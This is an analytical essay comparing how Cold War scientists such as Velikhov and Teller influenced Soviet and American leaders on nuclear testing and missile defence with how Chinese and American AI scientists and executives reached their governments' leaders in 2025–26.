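Congress acted faster on anti-satellite weapons, where it had only one programme to stop. In 1984 it banned tests until March 1985 and allowed up to three after that. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the House voted 229 to 193 for another ban in June 1985, despite Reagan's opposition. That September an American fighter destroyed an ageing satellite from which Navy physicists were still receiving data, and Congress then banned further shots at objects in orbit. In August 1986 the Air Force avoided the ban by aiming its next missile at a star.

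Velikhov told Spencer that after Andropov stopped Soviet tests in 1983, "the Democratic congress put on the real ban." He remembered it as covering money for all space weapons, although research on SDI continued. He also counted the ban as a success for the scientists' dialogue, but members of Congress had plenty of other reasons for it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can* mentions doubts that the United States needed the weapon, and worries that it would encourage a Soviet programme or obstruct arms control. The Soviet halt may have made their case easier, but that does not show that scientists brought about the ban.

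The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 1988, after cost overruns, technical trouble and the restrictions. The House had renewed the restrictions for three years, but by then there was little left to restrict, and it rejected a permanent test ban by 205 votes to 197.

### Velikhov's letter to Reagan

Cochran (1987) says in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the Americans got their export licence in little more than a week. Von Hippel and colleagues partly credit the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, who had connections in the administration. His connections didn't solve the Soviet scientists' visa problem.

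In September 1986 the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to choose sites for stations around the Nevada test site. US officials delayed the visas until after the planned departure date, then said the visitors could see the sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX. The Soviet side refused because the visitors were seismologists and knew nothing about CORRTEX. Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the administration "might as well have invited the Kirov Ballet." The seismologists spent their seven days in California and picked the sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps.

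Velikhov tried to break the impasse with a workshop in Moscow in February 1987, where Soviet experts presented papers on CORRTEX. He invited specialists from the American weapons laboratories, but they did not come.

By his own account, Velikhov then got past the State Department by writing to Reagan. Charles Wick, a friend of Reagan's who ran the US Information Agency, the government's overseas publicity and broadcasting arm, visited him in Moscow. Velikhov complained that Americans could work in Kazakhstan while Soviet scientists could not work in Nevada. He said this surprised him, since the project was private and Reagan believed in private initiative. Wick told him to write to the president. Velikhov gave him a letter the next day, Wick took it to Reagan, and "after this we received permission to go to Nevada."

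In April 1988 the NRDC announced that Soviet scientists would work in the field in Nevada for the first time, thanks to what its attorney called a "State Department visa decision", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*. Nine of them set up a station at Deep Springs, California, about 120 miles from the test site. The State Department's earlier refusal had delayed them by a year, according to the newspaper's report on their arrival, *Scientists Testing Verification*.

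Neither article mentions Wick or a letter, so that part of the story depends on Velikhov, whose memory was unreliable on other points. The permission may also have had another cause. Reagan and Gorbachev had signed their missile treaty in December 1987, and their governments later held an official joint experiment at the Nevada site in August 1988. The American government had little reason to keep seismologists out of a canyon in California when Soviet officials were about to watch an American nuclear explosion.

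If the story is true, Velikhov chose both his messenger and his argument well. Wick could reach Reagan without going through the officials who had blocked the visas, and the letter appealed to something Reagan already believed. But the letter only got some scientists into the country, and Reagan's policy on nuclear testing stayed the same.

### Teller and SDI

Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, could meet Reagan in the Oval Office. Reagan had visited him at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in 1967, as governor of California, and heard how lasers and similar weapons might stop missiles. According to the Nuclear Museum, George Shultz later called the visit "the first gleam" of SDI.

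Teller's later access to Reagan was more limited than that story suggests. Westwick (2008), in *Remembering Reagan and SDI*, finds that Reagan had heard about new kinds of missile defence from various people by 1980, while Teller was frustrated that he could not see him. Teller wrote to Reagan in July 1982 and got a meeting on 14 September. The national security adviser, William Clark, also attended and asked sceptical questions that undercut the presentation, according to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*.

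Reagan was already sympathetic to missile defence. He compared relying on the threat of retaliation to two men pointing cocked pistols at each other. High Frontier, a group that wanted to put hundreds of interceptors in orbit, also presented to him twice (*They Called It Star Wars*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Keyworth appointed a task force that included Teller, and in early 1983 it told Reagan that missile defence seemed technically feasible. Baucom (1989), the SDI organisation's historian, concludes in *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* that Reagan's decision makes sense only in the context of technology, strategic doctrine, arms control and domestic politics.

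The journalist Robert Scheer gives Teller a much larger role. In *The Whistle Blower*, his exchange with Hall, he argues that Reagan must have been counting on a breakthrough when he promised in March 1983 to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", because older ideas about missile defence offered no such prospect. Scheer thinks the breakthrough was the X-ray laser that Teller had promoted the previous autumn, which would use a nuclear explosion to power beams of X-rays.

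The X-ray laser did not become the centre of SDI, though Scheer may be right about what gave Reagan hope. Teller was due to see Reagan again on 11 June 1985. Keyworth (1985), in *Memorandum From the Science Advisor to the President*, warned the White House chief of staff that Teller would probably claim a single device could destroy every Soviet missile and ask for $50–80 million for underground experiments. Keyworth wrote that nobody knew whether the laser would work, but that if it did, it would be a powerful first-strike weapon, so "we have deliberately kept this program out of SDI's limelight."

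The meeting lasted about 15 minutes, and Robert McFarlane, the next national security adviser, sat in. Reagan recorded in his diary the bad news that Congress was cutting research funds, but did not mention the X-ray laser. Keyworth admired Teller and owed him much, but he had made sure the president's staff heard the objections before Teller arrived.

Teller therefore probably strengthened Reagan's belief in missile defence without controlling what the government built. He still had more influence with Reagan than von Hippel did, and he used it to promote weapons. The X-ray laser also depended on underground nuclear tests, which the NRDC's project was trying to end. Access by itself helps whichever scientist offers the leader something he already wants, whether that is restraint or a new weapon. A committee like the one Nixon abolished could have given Reagan a second opinion before he announced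 SDI, though he might have ignored it.

### How long the results lasted

Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests by decree and could let them resume just as easily. The scientists who supported the halt had no binding commitment to hold him to. The American halt took six years longer to achieve, but it bound a president who did not want it and was still in force when his successor took office.

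The Clinton administration then defended it. In 1996, when Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed an amendment on nuclear testing, a White House official warned in the Congressional Record that the amendment could derail negotiations for a worldwide ban. Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary* (2022), credits the 1992 law with prompting other countries to stop testing. This overstates the law's effect on Russia and France, which had stopped first, but the law did give American negotiators a deadline.

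The halt in nuclear testing has outlasted the 1992 ban. Under U.S. Code's *50 USC 2530*, a foreign test after September 1996 lifts the prohibition, and India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998. No president has resumed nuclear explosions since. By then the weapons laboratories had learned to work without them, and a president who wanted to test again would have had to justify the change. The anti-satellite restriction had no similar lasting effect, because its supporters needed a new majority every year to renew it.

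Support in a legislature can outlast a president's term, but legislators can also change their minds or lose their seats. In 1992, 68 senators voted for Hatfield's amendment, which would have been enough to approve a treaty. When Clinton had a test-ban treaty to submit, its supporters could no longer find the votes.

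## How Chinese AI scientists reach the Party leadership

When Reagan opposed a test ban, American scientists took their case to Congress. Chinese scientists have no such alternative, because China's legislature does not overrule the Party leadership. To change national policy on AI, they eventually have to persuade someone in the Party, and they usually start with a ministry.

### Who is in charge of AI

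Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start official talks. Later that year, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, mapped the Chinese AI bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* to work out whom American officials should try to meet.

He cautions that outsiders can't easily see the turf wars inside the Chinese system, so parts of the map are informed speculation. This caveat matters most here, since a formal chart may not show whose advice a leader takes. He also calls his charts simplified and incomplete, and notes that he has never been a diplomat or arranged Track I talks. He adds that the United States can't choose its counterparts alone, because Chinese officials will have their own views on who should attend.

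Three bodies are central to the map. Each has links to a Party commission, through which top leaders direct the ministries in one policy area.

| Body | Role in AI policy | Linked Party commission | Leaders above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces binding rules; runs the registration and testing of models | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Cai Qi |
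| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordinates the ministries; leads the plan to spread AI through the economy | Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission | He Lifeng; Ding Xuexiang; Premier Li Qiang |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises the leadership on the direction of science; funds major projects | Central Science and Technology Commission | Ding Xuexiang |

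Cai, Ding and Li sit on the Politburo's Standing Committee, and He sits on the wider Politburo. The CAC and MOST also serve as the offices of their commissions. A scientist who convinces the right official at either therefore reaches the Party's staff as well as a government department.

The CAC is the internet regulator, and for most of the past five years it tested AI models mainly for politically unacceptable content. Its interests have since widened, and in September 2025 two bodies under it published a framework of AI risks that includes loss of human control. One of them, the standards committee TC260, has a new working group on AI safety that Sheehan expects to shape how the state deals with the most advanced models. The group is an obvious place for scientists who worry about those models to take technical proposals.

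After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently told the NDRC, the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, but never announced this. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group to do this, but can't confirm it. The agency has ties to three senior leaders. Ding is formally responsible for it. Its former head is He, whose protégé runs it now. Ding and He both work under Li. Sheehan says he doesn't know how these ties affect the NDRC's influence.

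MOST has lost some of its regulatory role since a 2023 reorganisation, but it moved closer to the leadership when it became the office of Ding's commission. Sheehan recommends talking to MOST about where AI is heading in the long run, because it advises the leaders on that question.

Some ministries that often meet foreigners have limited power at home. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that the Foreign Ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI. The ministry relies heavily on outside experts, especially those at a Tsinghua University institute. The armed forces have their own science commission and pass assessments of AI upwards through a separate channel, so civilian scientists may never see the military advice that competes with theirs.

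Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several leaders. A scientist who persuades Ding may change research policy without affecting what the CAC tests for. Only Xi has authority over everyone involved, and Cai is probably the most important gatekeeper to him. Besides overseeing the CAC, Cai directs the Central General Office, which makes him Xi's chief of staff. Asia Society therefore expects warnings about AI that start in the CAC to reach the top quickly, though warnings from elsewhere may take longer.

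### Lectures to the Politburo

Chinese scientists have spoken to the whole top leadership about AI at collective study sessions, where the Politburo hears an expert lecture and the Party leader speaks. There have been two sessions on AI. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor, lectured at the first on 31 October 2018, according to the state news agency's official readout in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the second on 25 April 2025, according to Xinhua's official readout (2025) and a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

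Each professor explained the subject and made suggestions, and the Politburo members discussed it. The readouts give Xi's remarks at length but almost nothing of the lectures, so outsiders cannot compare the professors' suggestions with what Xi said afterwards.

An anonymous author in the newsletter ChinaTalk describes how these lectures to the Politburo are prepared. Party functionaries choose an expert and work with him until the lecture fits the leader's priorities. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said he prepared for more than three months. There can be up to three dress rehearsals for a session that lasts about two hours. On this account, the lecturer has little chance to surprise the Politburo, and any influence he has probably comes during the months of preparation, when officials are still deciding what the leaders should hear.

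The choice of lecturers also limits what outside scientists can do. People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, a list of the current Politburo's study sessions, names 20 lecturers between February 2023 and April 2026. Twelve came from Party bodies, ministries, the armed forces or state research institutes, and the other eight were professors or leaders at universities. AI still gets more attention than most technical subjects. According to udn's *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* (2026), it is the only frontier technology to have had two sessions. But those sessions were more than six years apart, and AI systems went through multiple generations in between.

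Ministries use the leader's remarks after a session ends. In 2021, for example, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain. If a scientist could get a sentence into Xi's remarks, officials might act on it for years.

Scientists may have influenced Xi's remarks in April 2025, when he spoke of "unprecedented" risks from AI and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2025), a collection of short comments by specialists, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI note that the leadership had never used the word "unprecedented" for AI risks before. Concordia AI organises exchanges between Chinese and Western safety researchers, so its staff have some reason to welcome signs of official interest, but Wagner and Zhou conclude that Xi amplified existing policy rather than redirecting it. They point out that he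 had already called for controllable AI in 2018, and that ethics guidelines from 2021 had mentioned similar warning systems.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment makes a stronger claim in the same collection. Xi said that AI could be a public good benefiting humanity, and Singer believes Xi took the phrase from a statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Venice in 2024. They issued it through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track II meetings. One participant, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, had also been lead author of a report calling AI safety a global public good. If Singer is right, an idea from a dialogue reached the General Secretary in well under a year.

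ChinaTalk says the scientists may have influenced the phrase, but that Xi meant something different by it. The scientists argued that reducing the dangers of AI helps every country, while Xi was talking about spreading AI's benefits, especially to poorer countries. He also said "international" where the scientists said "global", a difference missing from Xinhua's English report. Nor was the phrase new to him, since in 2020 he had promised to make any Chinese COVID vaccine a global public good. The wording alone is therefore poor evidence that ideas from the Venice meeting reached Xi. The call for early warning is slightly better evidence, because two months earlier China's new AI safety association had circulated documents in Paris that proposed warning thresholds for catastrophic risks, though the 2021 guidelines are also a possible source.

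Helen Toner of CSET noted that little had changed. The readout does not mention language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence, and Zheng became known for his work on computer vision and pattern recognition before the current boom. The Politburo may have discussed newer systems in private, but Zheng was an odd choice if the organisers wanted the leaders to hear about the latest risks in detail.

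Scientists also compete with people who want other things from AI. Segye Ilbo's *시진핑, AI의 군사적 활용 강화 주문…중국군 현대화 방향 시사* reported that Xi called for more military use of unmanned and AI technology at a 30 July 2026 Politburo session on modernising the armed forces. Evangelista's question of whether the security establishment could block scientists' advice remains open.

### Papers, committees and seats

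Lectures are rare, so most scientists have to rely on written advice. The premier appoints a group of experts as State Council counsellors, who send recommendations to the government through their own office. This route leads to the premier, and a recommendation needs further backing to reach Xi.

Academicians, the members of the national academies of science and engineering, can write reports that the academies forward to the State Council. The academies' leaders can hold a report back or ask for changes. Academicians have high standing, but political trouble can cost them their title. In March 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences removed Liu Guozhi, who had run the military's science commission from 2016 to 2021, from its list of academicians. Xi spoke about AI at the academicians' assembly that July, where the communication visible to the public went from him to the scientists.

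Internal reference papers may offer a faster route. Xinhua, ministries and research institutes write these confidential reports for officials. Editors choose what goes in, and a leader's staff can decide what he sees. A leader who takes an interest may write an instruction on the paper, and the ministries then have to respond to it. In principle, a scientist with a good one-page paper and an editor's help could have more influence this way than through a rehearsed lecture.

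The effect of all these papers on AI policy is very hard to judge from outside. Historians can read Yakovlev's memorandum to Gorbachev, but a Chinese memorandum with the same effect would probably still be secret, so the lack of a public example is almost no evidence that such papers don't influence policy.

Ministry expert committees leave better records. Gao Wen belonged to a committee that the government formed in 2018 to help implement its national AI plan. Xue Lan chairs another, on AI governance. According to Sheehan, expert committees under MOST published principles on ethics and governance whose language still influences major documents, including China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. This is the best-documented effect of any advisory channel on Chinese AI policy, but it concerns the wording of general principles, and a ministry can ignore its committee's other recommendations.

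A committee can also become less useful when its ministry loses influence. MOST led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews of sensitive research, including AI, but the industry ministry was in charge by the time these became a regulation in 2025. Scientists who had spent years building relationships with MOST officials would have needed new contacts at the industry ministry.

Some scientists hold seats in the legislature or the national advisory body, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, and can submit proposals there. The Party vets who gets these seats, and ministries can answer a proposal without adopting it. Scientists also lecture the legislature's leaders. In late October 2018, days before Gao spoke to the Politburo, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences lectured the legislature's Standing Committee on AI, according to CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL*. He urged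 them to set development goals rationally and said that China should develop its own core technologies. Xi made the second point to the Politburo that same week. With the two lectures so close together, it is more likely that Tan and Xi were both working from an established policy than that Tan changed Xi's mind.

Experts can also argue in public. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, collected articles that Chinese specialists published around the May 2026 summit, and stressed that they were not official policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement with the United States unrealistic and suggested narrow exchanges, for example on how to test models. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a return to official AI talks at the World Economic Forum in January, four months before the two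 presidents agreed to them. He may have helped bring about that agreement, or he may equally have known that officials were considering talks and tried out the idea for them, as Sarah Beran's colleagues did in the opposite direction.

### Who briefs leaders and who meets foreigners

The next table compares six scientists and scholars with Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who often speaks about AI abroad. A dash means the official readouts, Sheehan, Asia Society and ChinaTalk record no example, though there may have been one.

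| Person | Office | Documented contact with top leaders | Part in foreign AI dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Computer scientist at Tsinghua; Turing Award winner | Letter of praise from Xi | Co-signed statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety |
| Xue Lan | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance; chair of the national expert committee on AI governance | Three Politburo lectures, most recently in 2019 | Took part in the International Dialogues, Venice, 2024 |
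| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | – | Took part in the International Dialogues, Beijing, 2024 |
| Zeng Yi | Head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | – | Member of the UN's advisory body on AI |
| Gao Wen | Professor at Peking University; director of Peng Cheng Laboratory | Politburo lecture on AI, 2018 | – |
| Zheng Nanning | Professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University | Politburo lecture on AI, 2025 | – |
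| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister; honorary dean of Xue's institute | – | Called for cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference, 2026 |

The two men who lectured the Politburo on AI are not the ones Western scientists usually meet in dialogues. Only Xue has both briefed the Politburo in person and taken part in the International Dialogues. His most recent lecture was about emergency management, according to the Tsinghua SDG Institute. It took place four years before those dialogues began, so he could not have been passing on their conclusions. But Party officials had trusted him to brief the leadership before he became well known to foreign AI researchers.

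Xi's letter to Yao shows that Xi respects him. ChinaTalk describes Yao as a leading figure in training Chinese scientists, which would be reason enough for Xi to praise him, regardless of AI safety. We can't tell from the letter whether Yao has ever discussed the risks of AI with Xi. Fu must have dealt with senior leaders during her diplomatic career, but that was before most governments thought about advanced AI, and she may not have kept her access after retiring.

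People who never meet may hold the same views. Gao co-wrote a 2021 paper on countering the security risks of artificial general intelligence. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and wants lawyers and philosophers to help deal with its dangers. ChinaTalk concludes that Xi's chosen experts are closer to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneers who warn about its risks, than to their colleague Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of those risks.

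This is encouraging for anyone who wants the leadership to hear about safety, but it weakens the case that foreign dialogues are responsible. If Gao was already writing about these risks in 2021, he didn't need a meeting in Venice to learn about them. An idea from a dialogue could still have reached him or Zheng through a Chinese colleague. Showing this would require a draft, letter or recollection that connects the dialogue to the lecture, and none has appeared in the published accounts of either session.

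### Do the people who talk to Americans have power?

Sheehan noticed the same split while comparing agencies. He writes that those best placed to engage Americans "often don't hold real power within the system", while those who hold power often lack the experience or inclination to deal with foreigners. The CAC, his clearest example of the second group, writes the rules but has little experience discussing technical regulation with foreign officials.

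Asia Society agrees and adds that technical expertise is also usually separate from authority. It thinks the United States has the same problem. American officials who can test advanced models can't stop a company from releasing one, and the security agencies with more authority know less about testing. So the split may come partly from how quickly AI arrived, not only from China's one-party system.

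There is some good evidence against Sheehan's observation. In January 2026 Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, lectured the Politburo on the industries of the future. His academy belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts promoted as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. This is a closer link between foreign engagement and the Politburo than the two AI sessions provide. But Yu's subject was industrial development, and his academy does a lot of other work, so its membership of the association may have had nothing to do with his selection.

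Zhou Bowen is a stronger case. He directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is also a member of the association and published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI with Concordia AI in 2025. On 25 August 2026 he lectured the Shanghai Party committee's study group, according to Yicai's *陈吉宁：强化基础研究和关键核心技术突破，加大人工智能基础理论攻关* (2026). Afterwards Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, called for more research on AI safety, different rules for different levels of risk, and faster work on testing standards.

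A safety researcher would want those things, and Chen runs the city where many of China's AI companies work. But most of his remarks were about computing power, industrial uses and training staff, and the lecture's official title was about studying Xi's statements on AI. Zhou, who works with foreign safety researchers, spent an afternoon explaining AI to Chen, a member of the Politburo. He may have persuaded Chen to add the points about safety, or officials may have agreed on them beforehand.

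Some scientists become officials. In 2023 China sent Wu Zhaohui, an AI scientist who had become a vice-minister at MOST, to the international AI safety summit in Britain. Huang Ru, an academician in microelectronics, is a vice-chair of the NDRC. Scientists in these posts don't need an intermediary to get an idea into a ministry, but they are less free to tell foreigners what they think. The Soviet Academy's delegates faced the same trade-off.

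Top leaders sometimes meet foreigners directly. On 13 October 2026 Ding Xuexiang discussed the development and governance of AI with members of the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Tim Cook of Apple chairs the board. Ding asked the members to support a new international AI organisation that China is setting up. They praised China's achievements and promised to stay in its market.

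This looks like a ceremonial audience, similar to Gorbachev's forum for foreign guests in 1987, but the leader who chairs the Party's science and technology commission chose to talk about AI governance with foreigners, mostly company heads. He Lifeng is also used to dealing with Americans, as the regular counterpart of US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI talks within the trade consultations in September 2026. Experience of trade negotiations may therefore now be worth more than experience of AI.

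Because Sheehan wrote "often", these cases are compatible with the claim, but they count against a stricter version in which anyone who meets Americans must be powerless. The Chinese participants in a dialogue may include someone like Zhou, who can get a Politburo member to listen, and the American participants should find out which of them can.

### Looking for a Chinese Velikhov

Velikhov had Gorbachev's trust, a hearing from the military and American partners, and he was willing to act before the Politburo had agreed.

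Sheehan and Asia Society both tried to identify the people who matter in Chinese AI policy, and neither describes a scientist like this. Some people partly fit the description. Gao has lectured the Politburo and directs a laboratory with military connections, but does not appear among the scientists known for meeting Westerners. Yao has the respect of both Xi and foreign researchers, but his only known contact with Xi is a letter. Xue's credentials come closest, since he has briefed the leaders, advises ministries and takes part in dialogues. But he is a policy scholar, so Chinese officers might not feel they have to listen to him on AI as Soviet officers had to listen to Velikhov on lasers.

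We can infer very little about personal access from the lack of an obvious Chinese counterpart to Velikhov. An American making a similar list in 1983 would have found Velikhov's post at the Academy of Sciences but not his private dealings with the military. His later conversations alone with Gorbachev became known only because he talked about them. A Chinese scientist could be having such conversations with Xi today, and would have good reason to keep quiet about them.

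A licence to act ahead of policy is harder to hide, because using it involves foreigners. Congress knew about the stations in Kazakhstan within weeks. If a Chinese scientist had invited an American team to test an unreleased Chinese model before the ministries agreed, the Americans would probably have told someone. The 2026 accounts contain no such story, which is modest evidence that nobody has this licence or that nobody has dared to use it.

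The lack of such invitations would be stronger evidence if Americans had been asking for them. Velikhov had the NRDC's plan to act on. Asia Society reports that American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. A Chinese scientist might be willing to take a risk but have no suitable proposal to act on.

The risks may also be greater for Chinese scientists than they were for Velikhov. ChinaTalk notes that foreign education, once a career advantage in China, has become something of a liability, particularly in government work. Zheng's Japanese doctorate didn't prevent him from lecturing the Politburo. But a scientist who brought Americans into a leading AI company could expect questions from the security services, and would need a protector as powerful as Gorbachev.

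Scientists who advise officials outside Xi's circle are also worth studying. Velikhov's ties to Gorbachev began before Gorbachev led the country, and a scientist who now advises Ding or Chen could benefit in the same way if either man rose further. Outsiders cannot tell which of these relationships involve real trust, and an official who listens to a lecture may never contact the lecturer again.

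Xi already says much of what safety researchers would want a leader to say. On 19 November 2026 he told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Gorbachev also wanted disarmament before his scientists advised him on how to achieve it. The clearest sign that a Chinese scientist had influence like Velikhov's would therefore be a practical step that Xi allowed despite his officials' resistance, such as letting foreign scientists check whether a Chinese system is under human control.

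## How American participants reach the White House

An American returning from an unofficial meeting with Chinese scientists in late 2026 could learn from the newspapers which officials dealt with AI, but those officials kept changing. David Sacks, an investor, left his post as President Trump's AI adviser in March, and Trump did not fill it until October, when he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, remained in charge of the talks with China.

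### Who decides on AI and China

Bessent got this role because Trump had put him in charge of trade negotiations with Beijing, and the AI talks grew out of those, as Asia Society explains. The Treasury has little experience with AI, and Asia Society expected his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that wanted to take part.

Bessent has nevertheless been the administration's main voice on the talks. On 10 November he described the plans for them in a speech in New York, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, after returning from the summit in Shenzhen, he said on CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

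Clayton heads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after Trump's preferred term for AI. It deals mainly with domestic AI policy. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government about hacks and other incidents. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are to follow up on a voluntary accord that company heads signed at the White House in September.

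Clayton has spent his career in corporate law, financial regulation and national security, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He dealt with US–China economic relations when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, but he is not an AI specialist. A scientist with a proposal for testing models would have to explain it to Clayton, who is new to the field, or to someone he trusts.

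Bessent and Vice President JD Vance also belong to the force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Bessent is therefore the clearest link between the talks with China and domestic policy.

The White House science office, under Michael Kratsios, has worked mostly on promoting AI. Asia Society found little sign that he had focused on governing the most advanced models. But Kratsios and Sacks also chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of volunteers from outside government. The force has asked PCAST for a report on AI risks, and one of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which is close to what scientists discuss with their Chinese colleagues.

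Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department controls exports of AI chips, and on 16 November it tightened China's access to them. Bessent had spoken of differences between his department and Lutnick's over chips, but played them down after Shenzhen, saying officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions."

Those instructions can be hard to predict. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but on 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who is probably the closest American equivalent to Cai Qi as a gatekeeper.

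The arrangement had changed little by late November, and Bessent still handled China. The Justice Department created its own task force on 5 November to work with Clayton, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported. A week later, Clayton's task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

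### Who gets a hearing

University scientists make up a smaller share of PCAST than they did in Trump's first term. Eight of the 15 people who served on it in that term came from universities and only two were chief executives, according to Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026). In March, the White House named the first 13 members of the new council (*President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026). Twelve came from business, and the other was John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

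The council that will advise the president on the risk of losing control of AI therefore began with no university AI researchers. It can have up to 24 members, so Trump could still add some. According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the task force has promised to consult AI developers, consumer and civil liberties groups, industry and the police. That list does not mention academic scientists or anyone with experience of talking to China.

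Some former officials have a formal role. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as outside participants in the force. Other former officials met with the Chinese in Beijing in October 2025, along with academics, policy analysts and people from industry. That meeting produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The participants talked off the record but published recommendations to both governments, including one to begin official talks on AI safety.

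The National Committee, the American organisation that convened that meeting with a Chinese partner, also hosted a speech by Bessent, the lead American official, on 10 November 2026. His prepared remarks show what he wanted the National Committee to hear, but we don't know whether anyone there told him something he then used.

Other policy institutes have ties to companies and Congress. In March 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an institute in Virginia, announced the members of a task force on AI and jobs. SCSP's president leads the group with the Republican senator Mike Rounds, the Democratic senator Mark Warner and a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to SCSP (2026). The task force is not about China, but an institute that already works with two senators can more easily contact them about other subjects.

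Company heads have the best-documented access. On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House, and several signed the accord, which provides for internal and external reviews of their work (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was at the Trump–Xi summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September.

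A dash in the table means that the White House announcements and press reports cited above contain no example, though there may have been one.

| Group | Contact with Trump or his senior officials, 2025–26 | Part in talks with Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Academic AI scientists | – | International Dialogues on AI Safety; Beijing dialogue, October 2025 |
| Former officials | Rice and Sacks take part in Clayton's force; Sacks co-chairs PCAST | Beijing dialogue, October 2025 |
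| Policy institutes | Bessent's speech to the National Committee, November 2026 | The National Committee convened the Beijing dialogue |
| Company heads | Most of PCAST; White House meeting, September 2026 | Huang attended two official summits; people from industry joined the Beijing dialogue |

Only the National Committee and Huang clearly appear in both columns. The former officials who went to Beijing may have had no connection to Clayton's force. The split resembles the one in China.

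The table has only a dash for academic scientists, which probably exaggerates the difference between their access and that of company heads. A professor who talks to one of Bessent's aides has no reason to announce it, whereas company heads and the White House both like to publicise their meetings. But publicity is unlikely to explain the whole difference, given how Trump filled PCAST.

### What a company head can carry

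Huang had the kind of personal relationship with Trump that Velikhov had with Gorbachev. He flew to China with Trump on Air Force One in May, according to Business Today's *What transpired on Jensen Huang's last day as Nvidia CEO*. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported that he was still advising Trump on AI in early October.

Huang used this access to lobby for chip sales to China. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) credits his lobbying with helping to reverse a ban on those sales in 2025. If so, he influenced a major decision about AI and China, which no academic participant in the dialogues is known to have done. But Trump also gained from the reversal, since his administration was levying a "chip tax" on Nvidia's sales to China, as participants in the Beijing dialogue noted. Like Edward Teller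 with Reagan, Huang was offering the president something he was already inclined to like.

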